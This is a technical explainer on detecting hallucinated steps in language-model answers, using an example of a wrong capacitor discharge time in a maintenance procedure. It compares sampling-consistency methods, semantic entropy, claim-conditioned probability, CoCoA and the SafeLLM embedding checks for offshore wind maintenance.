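Treating the silent sample as undecided is a choice. A judge asked only whether the sample supports the sentence could reasonably answer "no", which would raise the score from 0.55 to 0.60. It is better to let the judge choose between "supports", "contradicts" and "does not mention", and to record all three counts. A technician learns more from seeing five contradictions and one omission than from seeing 0.55. Six omissions and no contradictions would produce a score of 0.30 for a different reason, such as the step being too obvious for most of the answers to include.

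The score of 0.55 is also not the probability that the step is wrong. If the response had given the correct 15 minutes, three samples would have supported it, six would have contradicted it, and the score would have been 0.65, making the right answer look worse than the wrong one. Both scores show that the model doesn't answer consistently, so someone should look up the waiting time whichever number the response contains.

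### The biographies experiment

Manakul and colleagues tested the five variants on biographies. A 2022 version of GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages about 238 people, chosen from the longer articles in an existing collection so that the subjects wouldn't be too obscure. Annotators compared all 1,908 sentences with Wikipedia and classed 761 as major inaccuracies (the whole sentence was invented), 631 as minor inaccuracies (part of it was wrong) and 516 as accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence was accurate had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the two disagreed, the researchers kept the worse label.

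Each passage had 20 reference samples. The first three columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Chance performance equals the share of sentences in the target class. The second column is a harder test because it measures detection of major inaccuracies only and excludes entirely invented passages. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its average label.

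| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Harder test | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.730 | 0.297 | 0.270 | – |
| GPT-3's mean negative log-probability | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3's maximum negative log-probability | 0.875 | 0.359 | 0.505 | 0.578 |
| BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.582 |
| Question answering | 0.843 | 0.401 | 0.481 | 0.611 |
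| Unigram, maximum | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
| NLI | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
| Prompting a model | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

Sampling methods didn't always beat the model's own token probabilities. In the first column, GPT-3's maximum negative log-probability did better than BERTScore, question answering and the unigram model, even though those three needed 20 extra passages each time. Only NLI and prompting clearly beat it. Both test whether two statements are compatible, which counting shared words or averaging similarities can't do.

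Prompting's advantage may be partly because the judge was ChatGPT, a newer model than the GPT-3 that wrote the passages. ChatGPT may have detected some false claims without using the samples. The newer judge doesn't explain the whole advantage, because GPT-3 still beat the unigram method when it judged its own text with only four samples.

The figures in the first column overstate how well the methods work, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate and flagging sentences at random would have been right nearly three-quarters of the time. A procedure with one wrong value among many correct steps is closer to the harder test, where the best method scored 0.532 against a chance level of 0.297. The results also date from 2023, come from a long-outdated model, and concern biographies, which are lists of facts with few dependencies between them. The experiment did not test for missing steps or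 steps in the wrong order.

The unigram variant is still used as a low-compute baseline. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, applied an n-gram version to short factual questions and multiple-choice tests, with four open models and 20 samples at temperature 1. In English, its AUROC averaged 0.74 on questions about capitals and 0.76 on the country in which a place lies, but 0.65 on official languages, 0.59 on science and 0.58 on the humanities. For science and the humanities, the models had to add a 20-word explanation to their chosen letter. This probably lowered the scores, because most of the words compared came from the explanation, which can vary while the answer stays the same. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations averaged between 0.79 and 0.84 on the same five sets, but it needs labelled answers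 and access to those activations.

Datta and colleagues convert the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula $1-\exp(-\text{NLL})$, which gives higher scores to less predictable responses. A perfectly predictable response has an NLL of 0 and scores 0, while a very surprising one scores close to 1. However, they write that higher scores mean greater consistency, so a program that followed their description would flag the steps with the most support.

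### How many samples

Manakul and colleagues found that results improved smoothly with more samples, but with diminishing gains. Their n-gram variant needed the most samples before it levelled off. Datta and colleagues later compared 10, 15 and 20 samples and found almost no change in AUROC. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), which measures how widely a model's internal states differ across samples, reports a small gain on four question sets, from an average AUROC of 0.76 with 10 samples to 0.78 with 15.

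These averages describe how well a detector ranks thousands of answers, but the technician has one procedure, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the support for a single step. If four samples out of ten support a step, the share of support in an unlimited number of samples could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74% (95% confidence interval). With eight out of twenty, the range narrows to 19% to 64%.

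Unanimous samples can also mislead. If the model would contradict a step in one answer out of ten, the chance that none of $N$ samples contradicts it is $0.9^N$, which is 59% for five samples, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. Ten samples are a reasonable start for an ordinary check. If someone's safety depends on a value, it makes sense to draw more samples and to ask about that value alone, which keeps the extra samples short.

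### How much temperature

The table applies the softmax formula to the cabinet model's four candidate waiting times at different temperatures. The last column assumes that every sample has the same words before the waiting time.

| Temperature | "5" | "15" | "10" | "30" | Chance that ten samples all give "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.2% |
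| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 | under 0.01% |

At a temperature of 0.2, a guess among four values can look like knowledge in about one check out of eleven. Test results also suggest that lower temperatures make wrong answers harder to detect. *HACK* (2025), which studies errors that a model makes with high certainty, reports that more of the wrong answers looked certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT rose from 0.84 at temperature 0.6 to 0.86 at 0.8 and 0.87 at 1, for one small Llama model on trivia questions.

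A higher temperature does not always improve detection, however. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Answers varied more at the higher temperatures, but detection did not consistently improve, and the best setting depended on the data set. Some of the extra variety was unrelated to errors. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection* found the best results at temperatures around 0.5 and 1, and much worse results at the extremes. As the temperature rises, long answers such as procedures are likely to suffer sooner than trivia answers. A single absurd token can derail every later step, and if a high temperature adds a 0.5% chance of one at each position, 63% of 200-token answers will contain at least one.

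The evidence against low temperatures is stronger than the evidence for any particular higher one. Temperature 1 is a sensible default, partly because the share of samples that give a value then estimates the model's own probability for it. At other settings, that share can differ from the reported probability. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that current inference software can return log-probabilities from the raw distribution, before temperature is applied. At temperature 0.2, such software would still report 0.40 for "5" while about 79% of the samples contained it. Where the provider fixes the temperature or ignores it, as some do for reasoning models, the user can only measure how much the answers vary and set the threshold accordingly.

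### Keeping the samples independent

All the arithmetic above assumes that no sample influences another. Typing "answer again" in the same conversation breaks this assumption, because the model may repeat the 5 minutes or deliberately avoid them. Each sample should come from a new conversation with the same system instructions and attached documents as the first. Features that carry memories between conversations should be off, and no software between the user and the model should store answers for reuse, because ten copies of one stored answer look like perfect agreement.

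Asking for several alternatives in one request takes less compute, but the model then writes them together as one list. It may give five different waiting times because it was asked for five alternatives, even if it would have given the same time in five separate conversations. Such a list can still help a judge find errors, but it doesn't measure how often the model would give each answer.

Hidden reasoning has to run again for every sample, because that is where the uncertainty about the waiting time arises. If the samples reuse the first reasoning and it reached an answer of 5 minutes, nearly every sample will contain "5", and the check will pass the step with a score near zero. If the samples use lower reasoning effort, the check measures the uncertainty of a model that reasons less than the one that wrote the response.

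### What a check costs

Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one response. With a reasoning model, providers usually charge for the hidden text as well. If the cabinet answer takes 200 tokens and the reasoning before it takes 3,000, ten samples use 32,000 tokens. Sampling need not take ten times as long, though, because the requests are independent and can run at the same time.

Comparing the response with the samples takes further model calls. Prompting a judge for every pair of sentence and sample takes 50 calls for the five cabinet steps and ten samples, and 600 for a procedure with 30 steps and 20 samples. The biographies needed 38,160 judgements, which Manakul and colleagues estimated would cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT at June 2023 prices. Making one call per sample to cover all the steps greatly reduces the number of calls, but the verdict on one step may then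 affect the verdict on the next. The obvious alternative is an NLI classifier, which came within 0.01 of prompting at finding inaccurate sentences in the biographies and is small enough to run on an ordinary workstation.

Samples often repeat the same stretches of text, so another way to save computation is to reuse it for the repeated text, as *Decoding Memories* (2025) describes. With two older open models and four question sets, this method changed the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT by no more than 0.04, raising it slightly in six of the eight combinations and lowering it in the other two.

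Reuse saves the most computation at low temperatures, where the samples overlap more, but low temperatures also hide uncertainty. *Decoding Memories* uses a temperature of 0.8 as a compromise.

### Comparing samples word by word

From a sentence score, the technician learns only that something in "Wait 5 minutes for the capacitors to discharge" is doubtful, while a word-level score could mark the "5". Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich built a word-level detector in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), for a competition in which teams had to mark the false passages in answers by various open models in 14 languages.

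Their program samples at least 30 more answers from the model that wrote the original answer. An alignment tool then uses embeddings to pair each token of the original with its closest match in each new answer, and records how similar the two tokens are. The median of these similarities is the token's consistency score. Tokens that score below a threshold count as hallucinated, and each word takes the label of the majority of its tokens.

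Suppose "5" has a similarity of 0.95 with another "5", 0.80 with a different number, and 0.30 with whatever it pairs with in the sample that has no wait. The ten cabinet samples give 0.95 four times, 0.80 five times and 0.30 once, so the median is 0.80. If six samples had supported "5", the median would have been 0.95. The median works much like a majority vote, provided the threshold falls between those two values. The gap between them may be narrow, because different numbers can have quite similar embeddings.

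The competition measured the overlap between the passage the detector marked and the one human annotators marked, dividing the number of characters in both by the number in either. This is a strict measure. If annotators mark "5 minutes" and the detector marks only "5", the overlap is one character in nine, or 11%, even though the technician would have found the error. Marking the entire 47-character sentence would score 19%.

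Comparing answers with samples from the same model achieved an average overlap of 40.9% on the ten languages with calibration data, compared with 37.5% for marking every character of every answer. In English the figures were 36.3% and 34.9%, and in Chinese and Swedish this method did worse than marking everything. Using samples from a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, raised the average to 46.9%. The best method, at 51.7%, was to have GPT-4o mini write five possible answers in a single request and then mark the false passages itself. The alternatives added little, since asking it to mark the passages without them reached 50.4%.

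Wastl and colleagues found that for answers by models with more than 8 billion parameters, sampling from the same model usually worked better than asking GPT-4o mini, but they warn that these groups were small and uneven. On the validation data, at a temperature of 0.3, five alternatives gave an overlap of 40.6%, about the same as the full set's 40.4%. At 0.1, with the same limit on how many likely tokens the model could choose from, the overlap dropped to 35.5%.

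The detector also depended heavily on a threshold fitted to each model. Four languages had no calibration data, so the detector had to use thresholds from other languages or models. Its average overlap was 28.1%, barely above the 26.9% for marking everything.

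## Comparing meanings and combining agreement with token probabilities

Comparing samples word by word is unreliable because answers with the same meaning often use different words. One sample may contain "Wait 15 minutes for the capacitors to discharge" and another "Leave the unit off for a quarter of an hour". Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Other methods use token probabilities with a classifier or further samples to separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording.

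### How wording inflates uncertainty

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy with an example. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94 nats. It would also be 0.94 if the second answer were "Rome", although the model's uncertainty about the capital would then be much greater. Adding the probabilities of the two answers that mean Paris gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

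The problem is worse for procedures because two long samples almost never have identical wording. If ten samples are all worded differently and each counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether all ten give a wait of 15 minutes or each gives a different time.

### Semantic entropy step by step

1. **Sample.** Put the same prompt to the model several times and save the token probabilities if the provider returns them. Farquhar and colleagues drew their samples at temperature 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Kuhn and colleagues had got their best results at 0.5, with older models.
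2. **Group.** Put two samples in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. An NLI classifier or a language model makes this judgement. It needs the question as well as the answers, because "15 minutes" on its own doesn't state anything.
3. **Add up.** Sum the probabilities of the samples in each group.
4. **Take the entropy** of the group probabilities.

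With $x$ for the prompt, $s$ for a sample and $C_i$ for a group, the last two steps are

$$P(C_i\mid x)=\sum_{s\in C_i}P(s\mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{SE}(x)=-\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\,\ln P(C_i\mid x)$$

Grouping takes little computation. The program compares each new sample with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches, so ten samples need at most 45 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that their classifier judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on conversational ones.

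A discrete version needs no token probabilities. It replaces $P(C_i\mid x)$ with the share of samples in the group. The ten cabinet samples form groups of four (5 minutes), three (15 minutes), two (10 minutes) and one (no wait), so

$$\text{SE}=-(0.4\ln 0.4+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 1.28\text{ nats}$$

This equals the token entropy at the number, because the shares of the four groups match the four token probabilities there.

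The version with token probabilities needs a correction for length, since a long sentence has a lower probability than a short one even when each of its tokens has a high probability. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token. The group sums can then exceed 1, so they divide each sum by the total. As with the mean score for a sentence, this averaging nearly hides the low probability of a doubtful number. For the ten-token wait sentence, a sample with "5" at 0.40 has a weight of 0.87 and one with "10" at 0.20 has a weight of 0.81. Adding such similar weights is almost the same as counting samples, which may be why the discrete version performed about as well in their tests.

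For anyone writing their own program, the 2024 formula given above is a better choice than Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 estimate, which averages the groups' negative log-probabilities with equal weight. For the cabinet groups, the 2023 estimate is 1.51 nats, which is more than the maximum possible entropy for four groups. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticises the 2023 work for introducing semantic entropy without proper theoretical grounding, and derives it from standard uncertainty measures for classifiers.

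Semantic entropy measures how much the model's sampled answers vary in meaning, regardless of which answer the technician received. The cabinet samples give 1.28 nats whether the response has the wrong 5 minutes or the correct 15. Semantic entropy can therefore miss an error that the model makes only occasionally. If nine samples give 15 minutes, one gives 5, and the response also gives 5, the entropy is only 0.33 nats. Nine of the ten samples contradict the response, so a SelfCheckGPT-style agreement score would be 0.9. Both measures are worth computing, since they use the same samples.

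### When the grouping goes wrong

The result depends on the entailment judgements. If the classifier treats "Wait 5 minutes" and "Wait 15 minutes" as equivalent because the sentences are otherwise identical, the groups become seven, two and one, and the entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.80 nats. If it also merges "10 minutes" with them, the groups become nine and one, and the entropy is 0.33 nats, the same as in the Paris example. The entropy would then not distinguish a dangerous disagreement about time from a harmless difference in wording. This example is constructed, and the hand-checked accuracy above doesn't show how often classifiers confuse numbers.

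Requiring entailment in both directions matters when answers state limits. "Wait at least 15 minutes" entails "Wait at least 5 minutes", because anyone who has waited 15 minutes has also waited 5. The reverse is false, so the two-way test keeps the answers separate. For long answers, however, Farquhar and colleagues merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this looser rule, a classifier that followed strict logic would merge the two waiting times. A simple safeguard is to extract numbers and units with ordinary code and never merge answers whose quantities differ after conversion to the same units.

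Grouping can also be too fine. Farquhar and colleagues sampled answers to a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. "Wait 15 minutes" and "Wait 15 minutes with the door closed" would also form two groups. Ten whole procedures would nearly always form ten groups, since each would contain some detail that the others lack.

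### The 2024 tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They used 400 test questions from each set and left out any accompanying passages, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered in single sentences, and GPT-4 compared the answers with the reference answers. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

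| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown a proposed answer alongside its other sampled answers and asked whether the proposed answer is true. Grouping answers by meaning raised AUROC by about 0.10 over entropy on wordings, and the result hardly varied with model size. The advantage over P(True) may have shrunk since then, because P(True) improved with model size and the six models tested, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, are now long outdated.

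In the 2023 tests, much of the signal came from the number of groups. Kuhn and colleagues found that ten trivia answers formed 3.89 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on conversational questions, where the count had an AUROC of 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.77.

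### Long answers and the questions behind them

To apply semantic entropy to whole paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues first considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it. This didn't work because the new sentences were often about something else, such as a person's family instead of their profession. They used a longer procedure:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
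2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The test used 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, and 45 of the claims were wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) had slightly higher accuracy after each method rejected the 20% of claims it scored as most doubtful.

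For the cabinet, a suitable question is "How long should the technician wait before opening the cabinet?" If the three new answers are 5, 10 and 15 minutes, adding the original 5 minutes gives groups of two, one and one, and an entropy of 1.04 nats. But a question such as "What must the capacitors do before the cabinet is opened?" will get "discharge" every time, so its entropy is 0. If two of the six questions are about the time and the other four have an entropy of 0, the average is 0.35 nats. Farquhar and colleagues report that badly targeted questions were the main source of errors. For a procedure, keeping the highest entropy as well as the average would preserve the result of a single good question.

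The original model also receives the answer written so far with each question, so a waiting time repeated in a later step will seem well supported, just as its token probability is misleadingly high. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 18 short answers per claim, or 540 for a procedure with 30 claims. And since the questions come from claims in the response, none will cover the missing dead test.

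### Claim-conditioned probability

Claim-conditioned probability, one of the scores Yeh and colleagues tested, needs only one answer, whereas semantic entropy needs several. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a model may be unsure of as it writes a word: what to talk about next, how to phrase it, and what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact should count toward the score.

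This is why the score sorts the likeliest alternatives to each word with an NLI classifier. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same meaning, and one that contradicts it as a different fact of the same kind. The program discards neutral alternatives, on the view that they begin a different claim. With $x_j$ for the word at position $j$ and $x_j^k$ for its alternatives, including the word itself,

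$$\text{CCP}(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{entails}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{entails or contradicts}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}$$

The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of these values over its words. Function words such as "the" always get a value of 1.

In the cabinet response, every alternative to "5" contradicts it, so its value is its probability, 0.40. If the alternatives to every other word only change the phrasing, the claim's uncertainty is 0.60. If another step's number has a probability of 0.95, and its verb has a probability of 0.35 because other verbs would do as well, the number's value is 0.95 and the verb's is 1, so the claim's uncertainty is 0.05. Multiplying the raw token probabilities would reverse the ranking, giving an uncertainty of 0.75 for the step with the low-probability number and 0.78 for the step with the low-probability verb.

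Fadeeva and colleagues tested the score on biographies of 100 famous people. FactScore, an automatic tool, labelled the claims by checking them against Wikipedia. The right-hand column gives the best AUROC among the four other scores: the product of the token probabilities, perplexity, maximum entropy and a simple form of P(True).

| Model that wrote the biographies | Claim-conditioned probability | Best other score |
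|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The gain over a single signal is 0.04 to 0.07. On 100 human-labelled claims from Vicuna, the score was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best of the other four and 0.72 for FactScore. That set is small, and Fadeeva and colleagues didn't compare their method with any that sample whole answers.

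The method needs the probabilities of several alternative tokens at every position. Using five instead of ten lowered AUROC by 0.02, and results levelled off at eight. A small classifier with 22 million parameters did as well as the standard one and added only 3% to the running time, not counting the time needed to split the text into claims.

The method did much worse in Yeh and colleagues' tests, but they scored short units of text instead of claims and took the probabilities from a second model rather than the one that wrote the text. Fadeeva and colleagues had warned against using a second model's probabilities, because that model might have continued the text quite differently.

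Maintenance procedures pose a more basic problem because a missing or misplaced step can make the job unsafe. Fadeeva and colleagues discard uncertainty about what comes next because missing or reordered claims don't make a biography less factual. If the model gave substantial probability to both "Open the cabinet" and "Test the terminals", a classifier would probably label the alternative as neutral, and the score would leave out the only sign that a step might be missing. The method is useful for times, torques and temperatures, provided the model hasn't already chosen the value in hidden reasoning.

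### Alternatives from a larger model

Savelli, Koudounas and Giobergia (2025), in *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, adapted claim-conditioned probability for the same competition that Wastl and colleagues entered, but only for English. Their program takes the alternatives from a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on the assumption that it knows more than the model that wrote the answer. At each word, the larger model receives the preceding text, and the program collects its most likely continuations until they hold 90% of the probability or the next one falls below 0.5%. The score for word $w$ is

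$$\text{HS}(w)=1-\frac{\sum_i p_i\,(P_i^{\text{entail}}+P_i^{\text{neutral}})}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the larger model's probability for alternative $i$, and the other two terms are the NLI classifier's probabilities for that alternative. Neutral alternatives count as support here because this worked better on the validation data.

Suppose the larger model gives "15" a probability of 0.50, "5" 0.30 and "10" 0.15. If the classifier assigns a 90% probability to "15" contradicting "5", and the same to "10" contradicting "5", the score for "5" is 0.62. If it assigns only 30% to each contradiction and the rest to "neutral", the score drops to 0.21. The score therefore depends heavily on how the classifier handles numbers.

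The method needs full access to the larger model's probabilities but only the text of the original answer. On 154 test answers, the passages it marked had an average overlap of 0.310 with those marked by human annotators, while Fadeeva and colleagues' formula scored 0.283 in the same program. Marking every word scored higher than both, at 0.349. The method's correlation with the share of annotators who marked each character was 0.300, slightly below the older formula's 0.309. The correlation rose to 0.324 after Savelli and colleagues multiplied all scores by 1.48, a factor chosen on the 50 validation answers. Multiplying by a constant can't change a correlation by itself, so the rise probably comes from capping the scores at 1. The gain over the older formula is therefore small and uncertain.

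One of their examples is close to maintenance work. An answer gave the dry boiling point of DOT 5 brake fluid as "212°F (100°C)", and both figures were wrong. The program marked "212°F" but not "100°C", because 100°C is the correct conversion of the wrong figure. A technician who works in Celsius would see no mark on the figure they needed. When a detector flags a value, it makes sense to treat every value derived from it as suspect too.

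### Variance of log-probabilities across samples

Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, proposes combining samples and token probabilities more directly. The program generates $n$ answers and, at each token position $t$, computes how much the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens vary:

$$\text{Var}_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln p_t^{(i)}-\mu_t\right)^2$$

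Here $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability of the token at position $t$ in answer $i$, and $\mu_t$ is the average of the log-probabilities at that position. Kumar used three answers at temperature 0.9 and flagged positions with a variance above 0.5. The method requires token probabilities for every answer, but no second model.

The formula compares the tokens' probabilities, not the tokens themselves. If three cabinet samples contain "5" at 0.40, "15" at 0.30 and "10" at 0.20, the variance is only 0.08 and the program flags nothing, although all three times differ. If two samples have "minutes" at 0.99 and the third has an unusual but harmless word at 0.05, the variance is 1.98 and the program flags the position. An extra word in one sample also shifts all its later tokens, so the program compares unrelated parts of the sentences.

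The tests don't show whether the method works. On 100 questions that the accompanying text couldn't answer, it flagged 72% of the tokens from GPT-Neo 125M, 65% from Falcon 1B and 27% from Mistral 7B. Kumar concludes that the larger model hallucinated less. But any specific answer to such a question is unsupported, so the lower figure could equally mean that the method missed more errors. Kumar reports no precision, recall or AUROC against labelled errors and no comparison with another detector. He also reports a flagging rate of about 60% for Mistral with a single sample, even though the formula would always give a variance of 0 in that case. Without a measured gain over either signal alone, the method isn't a sound basis for checking instructions.

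### CoCoA

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, keep the two signals separate and multiply them. For a response $y$ and samples $y^{(1)}$ to $y^{(M)}$,

$$u_{\text{CoCoA}}(y)=u_{\text{info}}(y)\times\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1-g(y,y^{(i)})\right)$$

The term $u_{\text{info}}$ is a score computed from the response's token probabilities, such as its total negative log-probability, its perplexity or its average entropy. The function $g$ measures similarity in meaning from 0 to 1, so the second term is the average dissimilarity between the response and the samples. Unlike semantic entropy, CoCoA scores the response the user received. It needs token probabilities for the response, but only the text of the samples.

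The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B on question answering, translation and summaries. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. These are the averages for question answering, with each response generated at temperature 0.

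| Score | Llama | Mistral | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| Negative log-probability of the response | 0.409 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| CoCoA, using that log-probability | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |

Multiplying by dissimilarity improved results by 0.03–0.04 here and by 0.11–0.15 on translation. Across all tasks, models and probability scores, CoCoA beat the probability score alone in 53 of 54 comparisons. The exception was summaries by Llama, where perplexity scored 0.458 alone and 0.450 in combination. Vashurin and colleagues report that the combination also beat dissimilarity alone on the vast majority of tasks, and that multiplying the two terms worked better than adding them. These figures come from the February 2025 version of *CoCoA*. The final version, published at NeurIPS that year, derives the approach from minimum Bayes risk, a rule for choosing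 the answer with the lowest expected error.

Semantic entropy did worse than the plain log-probability of the response in these tests, but it easily beat a score based on token probabilities in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. The two sets of tests used different models, tasks and measures, so neither ranking necessarily holds for procedures.

If one term is close to zero, the product is small even when the other term is large. The cabinet's wait sentence has a negative log-probability of 1.38 nats. Multiplying this by the judging model's agreement score of 0.55, used as the dissimilarity, gives 0.76. If the model had already chosen 5 minutes in its hidden reasoning and every visible token had a probability of 0.99, the negative log-probability would be 0.10 nats and the product only 0.06, although the samples disagreed just as much. With a reasoning model, it is safer to report the disagreement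 separately.

The choice of similarity function matters even more. Vashurin and colleagues used a model trained to rate how alike two sentences are, and they acknowledge that such a general measure can miss small deviations with large consequences, as in mathematics. With the dissimilarity of 0.055 from the BERTScore example, the product for the disputed step is 0.08. A sound step with the same log-probability, whose samples all give the right time in different words at a similarity of 0.93, would score 0.10 and so look more suspicious. On two of the question sets, similarity scores from an NLI classifier worked better than those from the sentence-similarity model. An NLI classifier is also the more sensible choice for steps that contain numbers, provided it has first been tested on pairs like "5 minutes" and "15 minutes".

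## Comparing sentences by embedding distance in offshore wind maintenance

SafeLLM checks maintenance advice by embedding distance, without token probabilities or an NLI classifier. Researchers at the University of Hull designed it for offshore wind farms, where technicians work on high-voltage equipment tens of kilometres from shore. Walker and colleagues presented it at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in Bristol in February 2024, and a revised version followed in October.

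### From turbine alarms to repair actions

Sensors in wind turbines report faults as alarms, and a large wind farm produces too many for its operators to follow. Walker and colleagues cite up to 500 alarms in 24 hours at the Teesside wind farm in England. Some are false, and others repeat in quick succession. The maintenance notes, such as "WTG1A HV MAINTENANCE", are also hard to interpret.

SafeLLM takes a sequence of alarms, such as "Converter tripped, waiting", as its prompt. A language model trained on past alarms and the repairs that followed them then recommends a repair in plain language. Two layers check this recommendation before the maintenance crew receives it:

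- The unsafe-content layer compares the recommendation with a dictionary of dangerous ideas, such as "No Power Isolation". If it is too close to one of them, the system alerts the operations manager. If the manager agrees that the recommendation is unsafe, it joins the dictionary.
- The hallucination layer generates several recommendations for the same alarms and looks for any that differ too much from the others.

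The February paper also describes the unsafe-content check backwards. In its description, the system discards recommendations whose distance from the dictionary is above the threshold, which are the ones least like the unsafe ideas. The October version, which flags distances below the threshold, is the better one to implement.

Only the hallucination layer could be expected to catch the wrong waiting time in the cabinet example. "Wait 5 minutes for the capacitors to discharge" sounds like careful advice, so it is unlikely to resemble anything in a dictionary of unsafe ideas.

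Walker and colleagues planned to use Llama 2, an open model, and the February abstract mentions fine-tuning it on maintenance records from EDF Energy. Neither paper reports a test of that model's recommendations. In the October version, they explain that the Teesside records lack understandable repair actions, with entries like "Work in A4" and "Back Up Battery Error". They used sentences written by ChatGPT instead.

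### Two ways to compare embeddings

Both layers use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to turn each sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. The encoder computes a list of numbers for each word in its context, adds the lists together and divides the sum by the square root of the sentence's length. The papers then compare the embeddings in two ways.

Cosine similarity is the established method. For embeddings $A$ and $B$,

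$$\cos\theta = \frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Follow safe practices" and "Ignore safe practices" score 0.81 because they share words and a subject. If the dictionary contained "Ignore safe practices", the unsafe-content layer would flag the correct instruction at every threshold the February paper lists, from 0.6 to 0.75. A threshold above 0.81 would let it through, but at 0.75 the layer already misses 69% of the unsafe test sentences.

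The cabinet sentences with 5 and 15 minutes probably score even higher, as with BERTScore. If a single embedding represented all five steps, the number would influence it even less.

The Hull group's alternative is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The papers give it in this form:

$$W(p,q)=\int_{-\infty}^{+\infty}\lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert\,dx$$

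Here $P(x)$ is the share of values in one embedding at or below $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the same share for the other embedding. These are the "probability distributions" in the February abstract, and each describes how the 512 numbers in its embedding are spread out. The abstract's "stochastically generated sentences" are the model's further responses to the same prompt.

For two embeddings of the same length $n$, the formula amounts to sorting each list and averaging the differences:

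$$W(a,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert a_{(i)}-b_{(i)}\rvert$$

where $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value in $a$. The distances are usually small. If the encoder scales its embeddings to a length of 1, a typical value among 512 is about 0.044, and the average difference between sorted values may be only a few thousandths.

Sorting discards the position of each value, and the positions carry the meaning. For example, the embeddings (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) both become (0, 0.1, 0.9) when sorted, so their Wasserstein distance is 0. But their cosine similarity is 0.01, so they are almost unrelated.

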